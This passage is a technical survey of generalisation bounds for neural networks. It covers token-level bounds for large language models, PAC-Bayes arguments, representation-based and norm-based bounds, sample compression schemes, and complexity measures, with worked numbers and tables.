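Four larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits. All four bounds were slightly better than the smallest model's, but they did not fall steadily with size, and two of the four models had worse bounds on the share of wrong first choices. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models have better bounds, but the results are stronger evidence that extra parameters need not loosen a bound.

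*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) treats each token as an example, which gives far more data. Given the preceding text, the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss averages zero, so the running sum of these differences is a martingale. Inequalities like Hoeffding's hold for martingales even when the tokens depend on one another. The larger number of examples allows much milder compression, and the bounds are informative for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice.

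The bound therefore limits the average loss we would expect if we kept every context in the training data and resampled only the next token. A model could satisfy the bound and still do badly on documents unlike those it was trained on.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derived a tighter bound of the same kind by taking into account how much the loss varies. They applied it to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, choosing versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The bound depends mainly on

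C ≈ (parameters ÷ tokens) × (bits per parameter) × ln 2.

If we round each parameter to 3 bits, C is about 0.10. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the penalties are roughly as follows (a nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Source of the penalty | Size | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | C ln V | 1.1 |
| Mixing in uniform guesses | √(2C) | 0.5 |
| Rounding the parameters | measured | 0.1 |
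| Variation in the loss | measured variation × √C | 0.03 |

Finzi and colleagues round the total up to 1.8. Adding the training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of 3.8, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. The bound applies to the rounded model with some uniform guessing mixed in.

These models have 20 training tokens for every parameter, so they are not overparameterised if each token counts as an example. The description length is the same for every model with the same number of 3-bit parameters, whatever it has learned. The main term is therefore close to the original union bound for a finite list of rules, although the list is enormous. The bound improves with scale because larger models' losses vary less and rounding harms them less.

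### A flexible class with a preference for simple rules

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." In Wilson's view, PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, and the older prior-weighted union bound already account for benign overfitting, double descent and the success of overparameterised models.

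Wilson recommends a very flexible class combined with a mild preference for simple rules, which he calls a soft inductive bias. The main example is a polynomial of high degree J, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, trained to minimise

(error on the training data) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it multiplies x, but more than a million if it multiplies x²⁰. If the data lie on a straight line, many polynomials of degree 150 fit them exactly, but the penalty favours the line. If the data have a more complicated shape, the model can use higher powers, and it can even fit pure noise. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2 and 15 with a penalised polynomial of degree 15, using three target functions and training sets of various sizes. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every comparison.

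The penalty does not change the VC dimension, which is 151 for degree 150 and one input, but a PAC-Bayes bound can reflect the penalty. Suppose the prior for wⱼ is normal with mean 0 and variance 100^(−j), and the data lie on a line. We can let Q follow the prior for every coefficient from w₂ upwards, so that only the two coefficients the line uses add to the divergence. The other 149 barely affect the predictions, since for inputs between −1 and 1 their combined random contribution has a standard deviation of at most about 0.01.

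Structural risk minimisation would put this polynomial in a large class and penalise it for all 151 coefficients, even if almost all were close to zero. I think Wilson is right that older theory can handle such a model. But getting informative numbers for networks also required new ways to compress the networks and new inequalities for text.

### Does the certificate explain the result?

A rule with a short description is guaranteed to have a small gap, but that does not explain why training produced such a rule. Dziugaite and Roy showed that their trained networks lay near large regions of weights with low training error. They left open whether stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, has to find such regions.

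The compression results have another weakness as explanations, because the researchers built the compressibility into the training. Restricting LeNet-5 to a small random subspace produced a small file, but people don't normally train networks that way. The ordinary GPT-2 small had a vacuous bound, yet it generalised much better than its compressed version. Lotfi and colleagues accept that a network may generalise without being compressible.

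Restricted training still doesn't guarantee an informative bound, as happened with the shuffled labels. A short file can fit only labels with some regularity, so the certificates are evidence about the data as well as the network. Lotfi and colleagues also tested the proposal that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent is essential for training to find good rules. Computing each update from the whole training set gave almost the same bounds, at 11.2% instead of 11.6% on MNIST and 75.3% instead of 74.7% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The randomness is therefore not necessary for the bounds they obtained.

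### Testing the representation

Another method, from *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses the outputs of a network's last hidden layer instead of its weights. The paper calls these outputs the network's representation. A final linear layer, the readout, turns the representation into a prediction.

They divide the training set into five parts and train a network on four of them. They then classify each image in the fifth part by a majority vote among the training images with the nearest representations. This lets them measure three error or disagreement rates:

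- how often the nearest-neighbour vote is wrong on the left-out images;
- how often the vote disagrees with the network on those images;
- how often the network disagrees with one trained on all five parts, measured on new images without labels.

The network trained on everything can be wrong only if at least one of these things happens, so its test error is at most the sum of the three true rates. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. After allowing for chance, the bound on the unmodified network's test error was 12.4%.

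Göring and colleagues used the 10,000 standard test images, without their labels, to measure the third rate. If we use the labels as well, we can bound the error directly. Let q be the error on the test images and p the true error. A sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, p satisfies

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

or p is less than q. Here n is the number of test images. The last column of the table applies this formula with 95% confidence to the test errors that Göring and colleagues report.

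| Network and dataset | Test error | Representation bound | Plain test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 12.3% | 31.9% | 13.1% |
| Plain network, CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 95.5% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% | 38.3% |

The representation bound is vacuous for two of these networks, even though both do far better than random guessing. We can get a tighter bound without labelled test images by counting the mistakes that the network trained on four parts makes on the fifth. This count can't exceed the nearest-neighbour errors and disagreements combined, so replacing the first two rates with it never loosens the bound.

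The three rates are more useful for locating a problem. Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% label noise. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily as the networks got wider, while the disagreement between the vote and the network peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell. They conclude that double descent arises in the linear readout, while the representation keeps improving. This fits the earlier account of double descent in linear models. Their experiment did not include the third rate.

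Another experiment tested whether the representation matters for generalisation by adding a penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in every hidden layer. The networks still fitted nearly all their training labels, but their test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from guessing.

Göring and colleagues also suggest one reason PAC-Bayes bounds are often loose. When they added random noise to the weights of a ResNet-18, the network's own accuracy fell to 67%, while the nearest-neighbour vote was still 84% accurate at the same noise level. A bound that relies on noisy weights therefore has to allow for a readout that noise easily disrupts.

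### Distance from the starting weights

*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, April 2026) gives a norm bound for networks with one hidden layer. The bound uses the distance each hidden unit's weights moved during training, multiplied by the size of the unit's output weights and summed over all units. A unit that moves far therefore adds little if the network's output hardly depends on it. Earlier bounds based on distance moved grew with the square root of the width, whereas the factor multiplying this sum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the width.

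In Lei and Xie's experiments, the bounds were below 1 even for highly overparameterised networks. They call this non-vacuous, but a bound on a ten-class error rate has to be below 0.9 to beat random guessing. Their formula also has a term for how strongly the hidden units respond to the training inputs before training. This term still grows with the square root of the width if the typical response of each unit and the limit on the output weights stay the same.

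Some formulas that look like generalisation bounds do not predict performance on unseen data. *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks* (Bapu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that does not depend on the network's width or depth. But we need the test inputs and their labels to calculate it, and we could use those to measure the test error directly. The result also applies only when there are no more training examples than input dimensions, which means at most 784 examples for MNIST.

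### Rebuilding a rule from a few examples

We can describe a rule by a few of its training examples instead of by its weights. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. Suppose the tasty papayas fill an upright rectangle in the softness-colour plane, and the newcomer chooses the smallest such rectangle that contains every tasty papaya in the sample. At most four of these papayas determine it: the softest, the firmest, and the two with the most extreme colours. Someone given only those four could rebuild the rectangle and correctly label all the others in the sample.

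The papayas left out act as a test set. For any fixed choice of four, a rule with test error of at least ε labels the other n − 4 correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−4). Applying the union bound to every choice of up to four papayas shows that, with 1,000 papayas and 95% confidence, the test error is at most 2.8%. The earlier VC bound for rules with no training errors gives 9.4%, using the VC dimension of upright rectangles, which is 4.

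Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d has such a scheme whose size depends only on d. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that it does, but their scheme could require a number of examples exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this to order d² log² d examples, plus a small number of extra bits. Google's multi-agent system Cogentic, running on the Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the result autonomously.

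The scheme rebuilds a weighted vote among rules in the class. We first put all the rules in a fixed order. Most of the stored examples have no labels and serve only to choose the voters. For each labelling of these examples that the class can produce, the first rule in the order that produces it gets a vote. The remaining stored examples, of order d log d, have labels and determine the weights. To choose them, we repeatedly find the example on which the current vote is worst, store it with its label, and reduce the weight of the rules that got it wrong. Anyone with the stored examples can repeat these updates and recover the vote.

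The hard step is showing that a small number of unlabelled examples is enough. These examples divide the class into cells, where the rules in each cell label every example the same way. In each round of the proof, either the voters chosen so far are good enough, or a new batch of order d log d examples spreads a certain distribution over more cells, raising its entropy by at least a fixed amount. The Sauer-Shelah lemma limits the number of cells, and therefore the entropy, so the process must stop after about d log d rounds.

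*Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) proves that there are schemes of size exponential in d that always return a rule from the original class, whereas a weighted vote may fall outside it. It is still unknown whether a scheme of size proportional to d always exists.

The new theorem does not tighten the bounds for neural networks. A scheme with k examples and b extra bits guarantees a test error of ε from roughly (k + b)/ε training examples, so the new scheme needs about d²/ε, ignoring logarithms. Other learning methods already achieve d/ε, the best possible order. If d is 1.65 million, as we assumed for the small Inception network, d² is 2.7 trillion, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also gives the same size for every rule in the class, so unlike the file-size bound, it doesn't give a better guarantee when a network learns something simple.

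### Predicting which network will do better

*Generalization bounds for deep learning*, by Valle-Pérez and Louis, describes a 2020 study in which Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 complexity measures. They varied common training settings and the width and depth of one type of network, tested how well each measure predicted generalisation, and ranked the measures by average performance. Most of the measures depended on the norms of the weights or on how much the loss changes when the weights change.

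A 2020 follow-up by Dziugaite and colleagues showed that such averages can hide serious failures. A measure could track generalisation when they changed some settings, but fail badly for other settings or random seeds. They argued that we should judge a measure by its worst performance across different kinds of change.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network drawn from the prior would produce the training labels. Across 19 architectures and five image datasets, the bound was informative and correctly followed many of the differences between datasets, architectures and training-set sizes. But it could not account for the effects of network width or the choice of optimiser.

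We can use held-out data to compare networks that differ in any of these ways. By the union bound, 10,000 held-out images are enough to estimate the test errors of 1,000 networks, all to within 2.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Cross-validation avoids setting those images aside permanently, but it takes more computation and evaluates networks trained on slightly less data than the final one.
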